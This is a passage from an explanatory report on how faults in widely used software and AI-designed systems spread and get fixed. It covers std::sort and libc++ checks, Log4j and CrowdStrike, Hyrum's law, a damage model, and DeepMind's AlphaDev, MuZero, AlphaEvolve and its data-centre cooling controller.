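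Libraries that depend on other libraries add further delays. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe fault in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to keep records of what they do. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google found that more than 80 percent of the affected packages depended on Log4j indirectly, and most were five levels away from it. A package at the fifth level often has to wait for the packages in between to be updated. For earlier critical faults in Java packages, Wetter and Ringland found that maintainers had fixed only 48 percent of the affected packages.

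All these faults were security problems, and newspapers around the world covered the one in Log4j. Developers have much less reason to hurry if a sorting routine is a little slow or goes wrong only with an invalid comparison rule, so fixes for ordinary faults may well spread more slowly.

### Checks that find the fault earlier

Since the last step is so slow, finding invalid rules before a program reaches its users saves a lot of trouble. Such rules can be hard to find afterwards. In a proposal on LLVM's discussion forum, Kutenin wrote that Google's engineers sometimes spent weeks trying to explain a failure caused by a bug that had existed for years.

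A large program may call std::sort in thousands of places, and the crash may not show which call is responsible. For failures that depended on how the sort arranged equal items, Kutenin's team recorded every chain of function calls that led to std::sort. They then replaced the calls one at a time with a slower sort that keeps equal items in their original order. If the failing test passed after a replacement, they had probably found the call that caused the failure.

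After the withdrawal, libc++ gained more direct checks. Dionne (2023), in *Add assertions for potential OOB reads in std::sort*, added boundary checks to the loops that had none. When a check fails, the program stops with a message that the comparison rule may be invalid. The change went in during May 2023, according to LLVM's mailing list. A later commit by Kutenin added the same kind of check to std::nth_element, which finds the item that would be at a given position if the list were sorted.

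These checks detect a bad access but not a bad rule that only produces the wrong order. A complete test of a rule checks every group of three items, about a million combinations for 100 items. Kutenin proposed a quicker method, in which the program first sorts the items with an algorithm that can't crash and checks that the result is in order. It then checks that tied items are equal to one another and that the rule ranks them before every later item. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 items take roughly 10,000.

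He also had data from Google, where testing 100 items instead of 20 uncovered 20 percent more bugs, but testing 500 uncovered just one more. *Add strict weak ordering checks to sorting algorithms* (Kutenin, 2023) added the method to libc++ in June, with a limit of 100 items.

In July Dionne asked whether the library needed three overlapping checks. Klauser replied that each had its own strengths, and the library kept them all. LLVM's *Categorize assertions related to strict weak ordering* later set out when each one runs:

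| Check | What it finds | Cost | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary check | access outside the list | fairly low | in the "fast" safety mode |
| Reversed comparison | *a* before *b* and *b* before *a* | up to twice as many comparisons | in debug mode |
| Test of up to 100 items | most other inconsistencies | high | in debug mode |

Developers have to switch these modes on. When Dionne added the boundary checks, he estimated that 99.9 percent of users had such checks off. The new code didn't protect those users, and the compiler could even assume that no bad access would happen. The checks do help developers who test with them on.

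LLVM's *Libc++ 22.0.0 (In-Progress) Release Notes* describe a more recent change: new search code for sorted collections that gives different results when the comparison rule is invalid. Developers who have problems with the new code can set an option that restores the old code. They still have to rebuild and release their programs, but they don't have to wait for LLVM to withdraw the change.

### Switching off the rate controller

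YouTube's engineers don't depend on other developers to install a fix. If they found a serious fault in MuZero's controller, they could switch their encoders to libvpx's standard controller, which is still part of the software. Every video encoded after that would be free of the fault. Neither DeepMind nor YouTube has described such a switch or reported using one, so this is an inference from the fact that one company runs the whole service. The design of libvpx supports this inference, since an outside controller can already hand any frame back to the standard rules.

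Returning to the standard controller would be easy too. YouTube would lose the average bitrate saving of 4 percent, but the videos would still play on the same devices. Engineers could also switch off the agent for one type of video, much as they added special rules for slideshows.

Finding a fault may take longer for YouTube than fixing it. A blurry slide doesn't interrupt playback, so it is easier to miss than an out-of-bounds access, which sometimes crashes a program. Once someone complains, YouTube's engineers can look for the cause themselves, because the company has the video, the controller and probably a record of the settings. Library maintainers often have to ask a stranger for an example, and the stranger may not be allowed to share the code.

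Switching controllers does not repair videos that YouTube has already encoded. Once the encoder has rounded a coefficient to 0, its original value is gone from the finished file. Encoding that file again at a higher quality would not restore the value, so YouTube needs the original upload, or a very good copy of it, to repair the video.

YouTube probably still has a copy to encode from. Streaming Media found that YouTube made VP9 versions only after a video had gained a few thousand views, so the company must keep something to encode from long after the upload. But no source confirms how long it keeps the originals, or whether it encoded the affected slideshows again.

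Redoing the videos would take considerable but manageable work. At 0.2 seconds per frame, 10,000 hours of video at 30 frames a second would take 60,000 processor-hours, or six hours on 10,000 processors. YouTube's specialised encoding chips would presumably be faster. The company would also need to know which videos to redo. That is simple if it recorded which version of the controller was used for each file, and much harder otherwise. It would then have to replace any copies on the servers that deliver videos to viewers.

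Viewers wouldn't need to do anything, except perhaps those who had downloaded a video to watch offline. The damage is also mild, because someone who saw a blurry slide can watch the video again. A controller that acted on something physical, such as a valve or a vehicle, might have effects that recomputing couldn't reverse.

### The CrowdStrike update

Withdrawing a faulty update quickly can achieve little. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection settings for Falcon, its software that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. The file made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

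CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new settings that referred to 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read outside its permitted memory, the same general type of fault as in std::sort. An automatic validator had approved the settings file because it was written on the wrong assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

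CrowdStrike noticed the fault and published a fix in little more than an hour, but repairing the affected computers took much longer. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. Many computers never stayed on long enough to download the fix. Microsoft reported that some customers rescued virtual machines in its cloud by restarting them, in some cases up to 15 times. Elsewhere, technicians had to start each computer in a limited recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

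CrowdStrike already tested new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and its customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent detection settings to everyone at once, partly because the settings had to keep up with new attacks. The company also treated them as data, separate from the program, but bad data can crash a program just as bad code can.

If CrowdStrike had released the file in stages, sending it to 1 percent of those computers and waiting an hour before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour would have been long enough because the computers failed as soon as they loaded the file, and the company would have seen them disappear from its network. The owners of those 85,000 would still have had to repair them. CrowdStrike promised in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) to release such files in stages and give customers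 more control over when they arrive.

Waiting an hour would have helped much less with the other two faults. Vaish's change was in LLVM's development version, where early adopters could try it, for almost three months before the release, but the fault appeared only in programs with both an invalid comparison rule and unlucky data. A staged launch of the rate controller could also have missed the slideshow failure, because it would barely have affected the average quality.

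## How does the number of uses change the risk?

Heavy use multiplies the damage from any fault that gets past the checks. If programs call a routine a trillion times a day, a fault that occurs once in a billion uses would occur about a thousand times a day. Heavy use can also make a correct change risky, because some programs come to rely on details that nobody promised would stay the same. But it gives more people a chance to notice a fault, and one careful review covers every use.

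### A simple model of the damage

The expected damage from a fault is roughly

$$p \times N \times q \times T \times h$$

where

- $p$ is the chance that the fault ships at all;
- $N$ is the number of uses per day;
- $q$ is the share of uses that trigger the fault;
- $T$ is the number of days until the fix arrives;
- $h$ is the harm per faulty use.

Here are two invented cases in which a fault has already shipped, so $p = 1$.

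| | Library routine | Live controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | $10^{12}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Share that trigger the fault | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Faulty uses per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Days until the fix arrives | 200 | 2 |
| Faulty uses in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Both faults occur the same number of times, so the worse one is whichever does more harm per use. Suppose the library fault corrupts memory and costs £100 each time on average, while the controller's fault blurs a slide, which costs a viewer the equivalent of a penny. The library fault then does £20 million of damage and the controller's does £2,000. The controller's fault could easily be the worse one if the library routine were only a little slow and the controller ran a chemical plant.

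The controller makes far more mistakes per day than the library, and only the quick repair keeps its total down. If its fix took 20 days instead of 2, there would be 2 million faulty uses, compared with 20,000 for the library if its fix took 20 days instead of 200.

The trigger share also affects the chance that a fault ships. A million random tests would have only a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the library fault. A random sample of 3,062 clips, the size of MuZero's test set, would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that triggers the controller's fault, although someone would still have to notice the fault. If the library fault had a 1 percent chance of shipping and the controller's had a 50 percent chance, the expected number of faulty uses, calculated before launch, would be 2,000 for the library and 100,000 for the controller.

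Testing AlphaDev's short routines on every order pattern brings $p$, the chance of a fault in one use, close to zero for wrongly sorted integers, so the number of uses hardly matters for that kind of fault.

The model is crude in two ways. It assumes a fix reaches every program on the same day, but developers rebuild their programs at different times. If they did so at a steady rate over 200 days, the average program would have the fault for 100 days and the total would halve. The model also depends on what we count as a use. A ten-minute video involves 18,000 choices of QP, one encoding and perhaps a million views. If each view is a use, the damage continues after YouTube switches off the controller.

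### How often do programs call AlphaDev's routines?

The estimate of trillions of calls a day comes from Mankowitz and colleagues, who cite three references for it but show no calculation. One is *Amazon S3*, a 2013 blog post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about its file storage service. The service then held more than 2 trillion objects and handled over 1.1 million requests a second at its peaks. At that rate, it would have handled only about 95 billion requests in a day, and those were requests to store or fetch files, not to sort data. The other two references are a list of LLVM's users and an article on how Google stores its source code.

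The estimate is still believable as an order of magnitude. By 2022, AWS reported an average of more than 100 million storage requests a second, or over 8 trillion a day, for that one service. Sorting is at least as basic an operation. libc++ is the standard C++ library on Apple's devices, Android and FreeBSD, and Chrome includes its own copy. A billion devices that each called the routines 1,000 times a day would reach a trillion. (Most Linux programs, and those built with Microsoft's compiler, use other libraries.)

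It is less clear how many of those calls run AlphaDev's code, because the patch uses it only for ordinary numbers with a plain comparison rule. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* reports that one of the most popular sorting calls at Google orders the fields of a Protocol Buffers message by number, using its own comparison rule, so that call would still use the old code. So would most programs that developers had not rebuilt since the patch.

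Sorting a long list doesn't necessarily call AlphaDev's routines many times. For simple types, the libc++ sort that Kutenin describes uses another method for pieces of 6 to 30 items, so a long list reaches AlphaDev's routines only when a split leaves a piece of three to five items.

DeepMind's Mankowitz and Michi (2023) separately estimate, in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, that the hash function in Abseil is also used trillions of times a day, again without giving a calculation. They also say that millions of developers and companies use the sorting library, but this doesn't show how often their programs sort short lists of numbers. Estimating the damage from a fault in AlphaDev's code would require the number of calls that reach it, and there seems to be no published count.

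### Hyrum's law

Suppose a program sorts runners by finishing time, and Ana and Ben both took 52 minutes. std::sort may put either first. In practice, a given version of the library produces the same order every time it sorts the same list. A programmer who saves the output as the expected result of a test might save "Ana, Ben". If a new version of the library puts Ben first, the test fails even though the sort is correct.

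Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, noticed that even simple changes to Google's core C++ libraries caused failures in distant programs. His observation became known as Hyrum's law. As *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) states it, once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

Before changing std::sort, Google's engineers measured this dependence by shuffling each list just before sorting it. With a valid comparison rule, shuffling can change the final order only among tied items, so a test that started to fail probably relied on the order of ties. After running all of Google's tests dozens of times, the engineers had found a couple of thousand that depended on such details in sorting and related functions.

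Many of these were golden tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. A golden test shows that the output has changed but not whether the change matters. Kutenin explains that this made the repairs almost impossible to automate, because the engineers couldn't tell from the test which order the program's owners wanted.

The same dependence can cause trouble in production. For example, two services might each sort the same records, compress them and compare checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the compressed data. If one service gets the new library on Monday and the other on Thursday, tied records can come out in different orders in between, so the checksums differ even though neither service has lost anything. Kutenin warns that such a mismatch could raise error rates and even lead to data loss. In a couple of places, his team had to temporarily restore the old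 sort so that other teams could prepare.

A staged release normally limits the damage from a bad change. In this example it creates the problem, because it keeps two correct but different versions running at the same time.

For a correct change, $q$ is therefore the share of uses in which something depends on the old behaviour. Testing the new sort on its own can't measure that share, because the dependence is in other people's programs. At least one such program is more likely to exist if the code has many users or has gone unchanged for a long time. Mankowitz and colleagues note that nobody had changed libc++'s short sorting routines for over a decade.

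AlphaDev's routines largely avoided the problem with ties because the patch limited them to ordinary numbers. Two equal integers are identical, so no program can tell which came first. The exception is among numbers with a decimal point, where 0 and −0 count as equal but a program can tell them apart. Programs can still depend on the routines' speed, as the 2024 complaints about sorting around 300 items showed.

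### Making the order unpredictable

Google used shuffling to vary the order of ties so that programmers couldn't rely on it. Its engineers contributed the shuffling to libc++ as an option. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes how the option also covers two functions that sort only part of a list. After these run, the library shuffles the unsorted part again, because its order isn't guaranteed either.

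This exposed some real mistakes. Suppose a programmer uses std::nth_element to find the 10th smallest price in a list, calls it again to find the 20th smallest, and only then reads both answers. The second call is allowed to move the 10th smallest price. If it doesn't, the program gives the right answer and the mistake goes unnoticed. Kutenin found several errors of this kind by skimming public code for ten minutes.

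Shuffling takes time, so libc++ leaves it off by default. During the LLVM review of the option, one participant objected that it would help Google prepare for a new sort but do little for the many other libc++ users who might rely on the order of ties. The objection was fair, since those users benefit only if they know about the option and switch it on. When the project later fixed another weakness in std::sort, the LLVM bug report did at least direct users to the option in case their programs depended on that order.

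Another remedy is to promise the behaviour that people already rely on. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) describes how a new version of Java changed the order in which programs go through the items in a hash table. Java's documentation had warned that this order could change, but JUnit, a widely used testing tool, ran tests in an order that came from a hash table, and some tests worked only in that order. JUnit's developers responded by guaranteeing an order that matched the old one.

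The company in that account randomised the order in its own copy of Java. It had to fix the tests this broke, but later upgrades could no longer break tests in the same way. Promising to keep the old behaviour instead is less work at first but limits what the library's developers can improve later. In C++, for example, std::stable_sort keeps ties in their original order, but it was 10 to 15 percent slower than std::sort in Google's benchmarks and needed extra memory.

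Programs can come to rely even on randomness. *Software Engineering at Google* mentions code that used the varying order of a hash table as a crude random-number generator. That code would break if the order became fixed again.

### The same failure everywhere

Every program that uses the same version of a sorting routine shares its faults, which makes them easier to fix. If one user sends the maintainers a list that makes the routine fail, they can usually reproduce the failure on their own computers and check that the fix works.

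Wide use also helps attackers. libc++'s std::sort is based on quicksort, which picks an item, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then repeats this on each side. If it keeps picking one of the smallest or largest items, each split removes very few items and the work grows with the square of the list's length. Kutenin demonstrated this on the original C++ sort with a comparison rule designed to make every pick a bad one. The sort needed about 2.6 million comparisons for 3,200 items and 10.3 million for 6,400. With well-balanced splits, a sort would need around 80,000 for the longer list.

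The C++ libraries from GCC and Microsoft guarded against this by switching to heapsort after too many rounds of splitting. According to *cppcon sort 2023* (2023), a set of conference slides by Kutenin, libc++ went seven years without such a guard. In Google's own programs, only one in several thousand calls to std::sort reached the new fallback, and overall speed did not clearly improve.

The weakness was therefore nearly harmless as long as difficult lists arose only by accident, but an attacker can make them on purpose. Suppose a website sorts numbers that visitors submit. The attacker can study the sorting library's public source code, prepare a list that forces bad splits every time, and send it to every site that uses the library. For those requests, $q$ is 1 instead of one in several thousand.

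Invalid comparison rules give attackers a similar opening. A developer who tests a program only on lists of up to 30 simple items might see no problem, but an attacker who can add a 31st item might be able to crash it.

A similar attack on hash tables is called hash flooding. An attacker who knows the hash function chooses thousands of names that all land in the same place, so the program has to search through them one by one. Using a different random starting value for each run makes such names much harder to prepare, but it also makes accidental failures harder to reproduce. libc++'s shuffling option therefore lets developers fix the starting value, without which, LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* notes, results are not reproducible.

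Using several different routines would spread the risk without necessarily reducing it. If ten independently written sorts each had a tenth of the uses and a 1 percent chance of a serious fault, the expected damage would be the same as for one shared routine with a 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one sort has a fault rises to almost 10 percent, but a single fault affects only a tenth of the uses. Ten routines would make sense where one total failure would be much worse than ten smaller ones, although somebody would have to review all ten.

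### New kinds of video

MuZero's controller would also repeat the same mistake on the same clip, but its inputs change because people keep uploading new kinds of video.

The 0.1 percent of videos that the invented controller handles badly might all be recorded lectures. If a popular new recording app raised their share to 0.5 percent, the number of faulty encodings would rise from 100,000 a day to 500,000, even though nobody had changed the controller. The test results from before launch would still be accurate for the old mix of videos but a poor guide to the new one.

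An engineer can replay one blurry lecture and see which QPs were wrong, but can't tell from it how many other lectures have the same fault or what people will upload next year. To find out, the engineers would have to repeat the comparison with the standard controller on recent uploads.

Ordinary code can also fail on new inputs, as Java's binary search did when lists grew to a billion items. But once someone had found that fault, a programmer could state the exact limit that caused it, whereas the videos that the network handles badly may have no simple description.

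An uploader could also try to design a video that confuses the controller. This would usually spoil mainly the uploader's own video, so the incentive is weaker than for an attack on a sorting routine, which can slow down or crash someone else's service.

### When more users make each user safer

More users find faults sooner. Let $r$ be the chance that a faulty use leads to a useful report. On average, there will be $1/r$ faulty uses before the first report, and then more until the fix arrives:

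$$\text{faulty uses} \approx \frac{1}{r} + N \times q \times T_{\text{fix}}$$

Here $T_{\text{fix}}$ is the time from the first report until the fix arrives. The number of uses per day, $N$, appears only in the second term. A popular library gets its first report sooner, but after the same number of faulty uses.

Suppose one faulty use in 10,000 leads to a report, and a fix arrives 190 days after the report. The table compares the invented library routine with another that has the same fault but 1 percent as many uses.

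| | Popular library | Less popular library |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty uses per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Days until the first report | 10 | 1,000 |
| Faulty uses before the first report | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty uses during the repair | 190,000 | 1,900 |
| Faulty uses in total | 200,000 | 11,900 |
| Days that a user is exposed | 200 | 1,190 |

The popular library causes about 17 times as much total damage, but each of its users is exposed for about a sixth as long. A developer choosing a library can therefore reasonably prefer the popular one, though its maintainers have good reason to be more careful than those of a small project. Almost all of the popular library's damage comes after the first report, so distributing fixes faster would reduce it much more than faster discovery would.

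This advantage depends on people reporting the fault, and someone who sees a blurry slide may blame the person who made it. If only one faulty use in 10 million led to a report, the first report about the popular library would take 10,000 days, or 27 years, to arrive.

Reporting a fault also helps only if someone fixes it. Developers reported the quadratic worst-case running time of libc++'s sort in 2014, 2017 and 2018, but a fix proposed in 2017 was never merged. LLVM 14 fixed the problem in March 2022, so finding the fault had not been the main obstacle for years.

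The benefit of scale is clearer for review. If 1,000 companies each wrote their own sorting routine and spent one day checking it, they would spend 1,000 days on brief reviews. If they shared one routine, they could spend 100 days reviewing it much more thoroughly and still save 900 days. A maintainer can also justify far more effort on a routine that runs a trillion times a day than on one that runs a thousand times, because the same review prevents more damage when the routine is used more.

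## What changes when reviewed code goes on to make live decisions?

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's code-writing system, produced a formula of a few lines that scores the machines that could run a job in Google's data centres. Google's engineers tested the formula before installing it, but nobody approves its individual choices. The formula was handed over as code, like AlphaDev's sorting routines, but it also makes decisions in a running service, as MuZero's rate controller does.

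### Reading the rule and approving its decisions

The contrast between handing over a design and acting in production combines two separate questions. One is whether a person can read the decision rule, which may be code or a network. The other is whether the rule then runs without anyone approving each decision.

People can also approve a frozen network, such as the rate controller's, but they see only its test results, not how it reaches its decisions. Anyone can count the comparisons AlphaDev's routines make by reading the code. To answer a similar question about a network, an engineer has to test it on examples, and can't be sure how it will behave on the ones nobody tried.

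The answers combine differently for several other Google systems. They include two rules that a compiler can use to make programs smaller, one a neural network and the other generated C++ code. Another system first made recommendations to the staff who cool Google's data centres and later controlled the cooling directly.

| System | Can a person read the rule? | Who approves each decision? |
|---|---|---|
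| AlphaDev's sorting routines | yes | nobody |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula | yes | nobody |
| Generated compiler rule | yes | nobody, but developers can test the finished program |
| Neural compiler rule | no | nobody, but developers can test the finished program |
| MuZero rate controller | no | nobody |
| Cooling system, 2016 | no | data-centre staff |
| Cooling system, 2018 | no | nobody, but staff can take over |

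Nobody approves each sort that AlphaDev's routines carry out, but they are still the easiest case because each list of numbers has one correct order. A scheduler's decisions can't be checked against a known answer in this way. Several machines may be able to run a job, and the best choice depends partly on jobs that haven't arrived yet.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for code

AlphaEvolve comes from the same laboratory as the game-playing agents but doesn't descend from them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a combination of language models and evolution that extends FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. It works like this:

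1. A programmer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits. Novikov and colleagues used a fast model for most of the ideas and a more capable one for occasional better suggestions.
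4. The evaluation function runs the edited program. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a single approach. Language models often write code that doesn't work, but the evaluation filters it out. The method therefore suits only problems where a computer can score the answer.

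The scheduling formula was meant to reduce wasted capacity in Borg, Google's cluster manager, which assigns jobs to machines. When a machine runs out of memory, most new jobs can't use its free processors, and engineers call that capacity stranded. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg already used. It scored each new version of the rule in a simulator of Google's data centres, which replayed historical records of jobs and machines.

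### What the scheduling formula computes

The formula uses only four numbers: the processor capacity and memory that a job needs, and the amounts that a machine has free. Let $c$ be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and a higher score is better. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

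| Machine | Free before | $c$ | $m$ | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| B | 20 cores, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 18 cores, 2 GB |
| C | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 cores, 24 GB |

Machine B gets by far the worst score, because the job would leave it with 18 spare cores but hardly any memory. Machines A and C are equally balanced, and C wins because it has more room. Balance usually matters more than room, since $c + m$ can't exceed 2 but the fractions have no upper limit.

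The formula is short enough for a reader to find things to ask about. It gives roomier machines a better score, so it tends to spread jobs out. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* explains that data centres also need some completely empty machines, for example to install updates. A reviewer might therefore ask whether the formula leaves enough machines empty, although Borg also takes other objectives into account and may well leave enough. The formula would also divide by zero if a job needed no memory, so either Borg never receives such a job or the production version needs a special case for it.

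How much capacity the formula saves across a whole data centre depends on which jobs arrive and in what order, so Google had to measure the savings rather than infer them from reading the formula.

### The test results and the choice of readable code

Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent jobs and machines that AlphaEvolve hadn't used in its search. It did better than the existing rule, so Google installed it across all its data centres. Measurements after installation matched the simulator's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

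The figure comes from Google, and nobody outside the company can check it. Novikov and colleagues also don't say whether Google installed the formula in stages. Going back to the old rule should have been easy, though, because Borg had used it until then.

Borg limits the harm a bad score can do. It first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the formula ranks only those. A poor formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The same limit would work just as well with a neural network, so it doesn't explain why Google preferred code.

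The AlphaEvolve paper reports that Google chose the formula over a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If an important job ends up on the wrong machine, for instance, an engineer can work out both machines' scores by hand and see which term made the difference.

On this account, Google gave up nothing by choosing readable code. But Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and don't describe the network, so readers can't tell how large the gap was or how much work went into the alternative. A problem with four inputs also suits a short formula unusually well. The rate controller receives statistics on every frame of a clip, so a readable rule might do worse there.

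### AlphaEvolve in 2026

AlphaEvolve has since produced or improved other rules for making frequent decisions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, an overview from May 2026, mentions cache replacement, which means choosing what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full. AlphaEvolve helped find better policies in two days, while earlier work had taken people months.

It also improved the rules that Spanner, a Google database, uses to reorganise stored data. With the new rules, the database reportedly writes 20 percent less in total for each piece of data a user saves. If saving 1 GB used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB.

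Other uses are closer to AlphaDev's, because the output is a faster version of a fixed calculation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that computes on encrypted data, and only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other businesses, and Google DeepMind names the payments company Klarna and the logistics company FM Logistic among the tool's users.

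People can read the code AlphaEvolve writes, but when that code changes a neural network, they may still be unable to read the rule behind the network's answers. For example, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that looks for workable ways to run an electricity grid. The share of problems for which the network found one rose from 14 percent to over 88 percent.

### A neural network and generated code do the same job

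The closest direct comparison between a readable rule and a network comes from the LLVM compiler. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) first presented the results in *Magellan*, a talk at the LLVM developers' meeting in October. A longer paper with the same title (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) followed in January.

The decision is whether the compiler should inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function has 30 instructions. If only one place in the program calls it, the compiler can copy it there and delete the original, which saves the call. If 50 places call it, copying it to all of them and deleting the original adds 49 × 30 = 1,470 instructions, minus whatever the compiler saves by removing the calls and simplifying the copies.

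LLVM's developers wrote a rule by hand for deciding when to inline a function. Google also trained a neural network to make this decision in a way that keeps programs small, and uses it for Chrome on phones, the Fuchsia operating system and the Google Search app for Android. Chen and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve to write a C++ rule for the same job, starting from one that never inlined anything. They scored each version by the size of a Google search application compiled with it.

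They compared the results on more than ten of Google's production programs:

| Rule | Lines of code | Average reduction in program size |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 2,115 | baseline |
| Neural network | not applicable | 8.52% |
| Generated C++ | 143 | 8.79% |

A program that is 100 megabytes with the hand-written rule would be about 91.5 with the network and 91.2 with the generated code. Chen and colleagues described the last two as on par in their talk, which seems right.

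The network in this comparison was about two years old, and Chen and colleagues hadn't retrained it, although the compiler and Google's programs had since changed. A retrained network might have won. But needing retraining is a disadvantage, and the generated code kept its small lead on four versions of the search application from successive months.

The generated code could also use more information than the network. The network receives 38 measurements of each call and its surroundings, whereas the C++ rule could look up any information the compiler has about the program. When Chen and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve to the same 38 measurements, the generated code reduced the search application's size by 4.27 percent instead of 5.23 percent, so some of its performance came from the additional information.

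The researchers work for Google and Google DeepMind or have collaborated with them, so this isn't an independent test of AlphaEvolve. At least one of them, Mircea Trofin, also helped build the neural system, so they had a stake in both systems. Neither the talk nor the paper reports that Google has replaced the network with the generated code.

The line counts also exaggerate the difference between the two pieces of code, because the hand-written rule has a broader scope. Chen and colleagues warn that a generated rule of similar scope might be longer.

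### How readable is the generated code?

A programmer can follow the 143 lines. The code strongly favors inlining functions that are called from only one place, and it penalizes some instructions more than others. Comments explain the ideas, although a comment written by a language model is only a possible explanation of why something works.

A second rule, designed to make programs faster, is harder to interpret. A tuning program chose its numbers by trying many combinations. One line makes the compiler more reluctant to inline once the calling function has more than 9,207 instructions. The line's effect is clear, but the threshold is 9,207 rather than 9,000 only because 9,207 scored well. In that respect, the threshold resembles a weight in a neural network, though the rule has only ten such numbers to examine.

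Readable code also helps only if someone reads it carefully. The published rule for program size contains a bug much like the one in Java's binary search. The rule starts with a limit of 25 on a function's size and subtracts penalties from it. The limit is stored as an integer that can't be negative, so subtracting 5 from 0 gives 4,294,967,291. The code tries to prevent this by taking the larger of 0 and the result, but by then the result is already huge.

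With the published numbers, the limit can drop from 25 to 5 and then to 0. Another penalty would make the rule accept functions of practically any size. That penalty applies only when a call's data types don't match the function's, which LLVM may never allow at this point, so the mistake may be harmless for now. But it would cause trouble immediately if an engineer raised the first penalty from 20 to 30.

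Even then, the program would be bloated but still correct, because LLVM checks that inlining is legal before it applies either rule. With readable code, someone can find the mistake before it causes trouble and fix it by moving the check. A similar weakness in the network would be found only if somebody happened to compile a program that triggered it.

### When Google's cooling system stopped asking for approval

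Google's data centre cooling system went from recommending settings to controlling them directly in two years, and neural networks made the predictions at both stages. In 2016, DeepMind described networks trained on past readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within safe limits.

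In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow them, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) explains. The managers couldn't read the networks, but they could reject any recommendation that looked wrong.

Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the work across more equipment. But they asked for a change because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The version that replaced it acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person who had to approve every action would have little time for anything else, and might well start approving them without looking.

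Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for direct control. Before acting, the system estimates its uncertainty and discards low-confidence actions. The remaining actions must fall within limits set by the operators and pass a second check by the data centre's local control system. The cloud software also communicates constantly with the equipment.

The other safeguards deal with problems during operation. The system monitors itself continuously, and if it breaks a safety limit, it automatically switches to a neutral state, smoothly enough to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. Conventional rules are ready to take over, and the operators can override the system at any time.

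None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand the network. The local control system can reject an unsafe setting regardless of how the network produced it. This check works well for dangers operators can describe in advance, such as a temperature that is too high. It wouldn't catch a safe but wasteful setting.

Google also accepted smaller savings by restricting the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. In the first nine months of direct control, the improvement over past performance rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent as the system collected more data. The 40 percent from 2016 came from a test under different conditions, so comparing it with these figures can't isolate the effect of removing the human step.

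The operators could still learn from watching the system. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, was surprised that it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. He could explain why the strategy worked after seeing it, though he couldn't have found it by reading the network.

### Circuits that nobody can recall

AlphaEvolve has also changed the design of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in Verilog, a programming language for hardware. Novikov and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to make an arithmetic circuit smaller and use less power without changing what the circuit computes. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits.

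For example, two whole numbers from 0 to 255 add up to at most 510, which fits in 9 binary digits. If a circuit reserves 10 digits for the sum, the first is always 0, so a designer can safely remove it. Removing two digits would make the circuit give wrong answers, such as 44 for the sum of 200 and 100.

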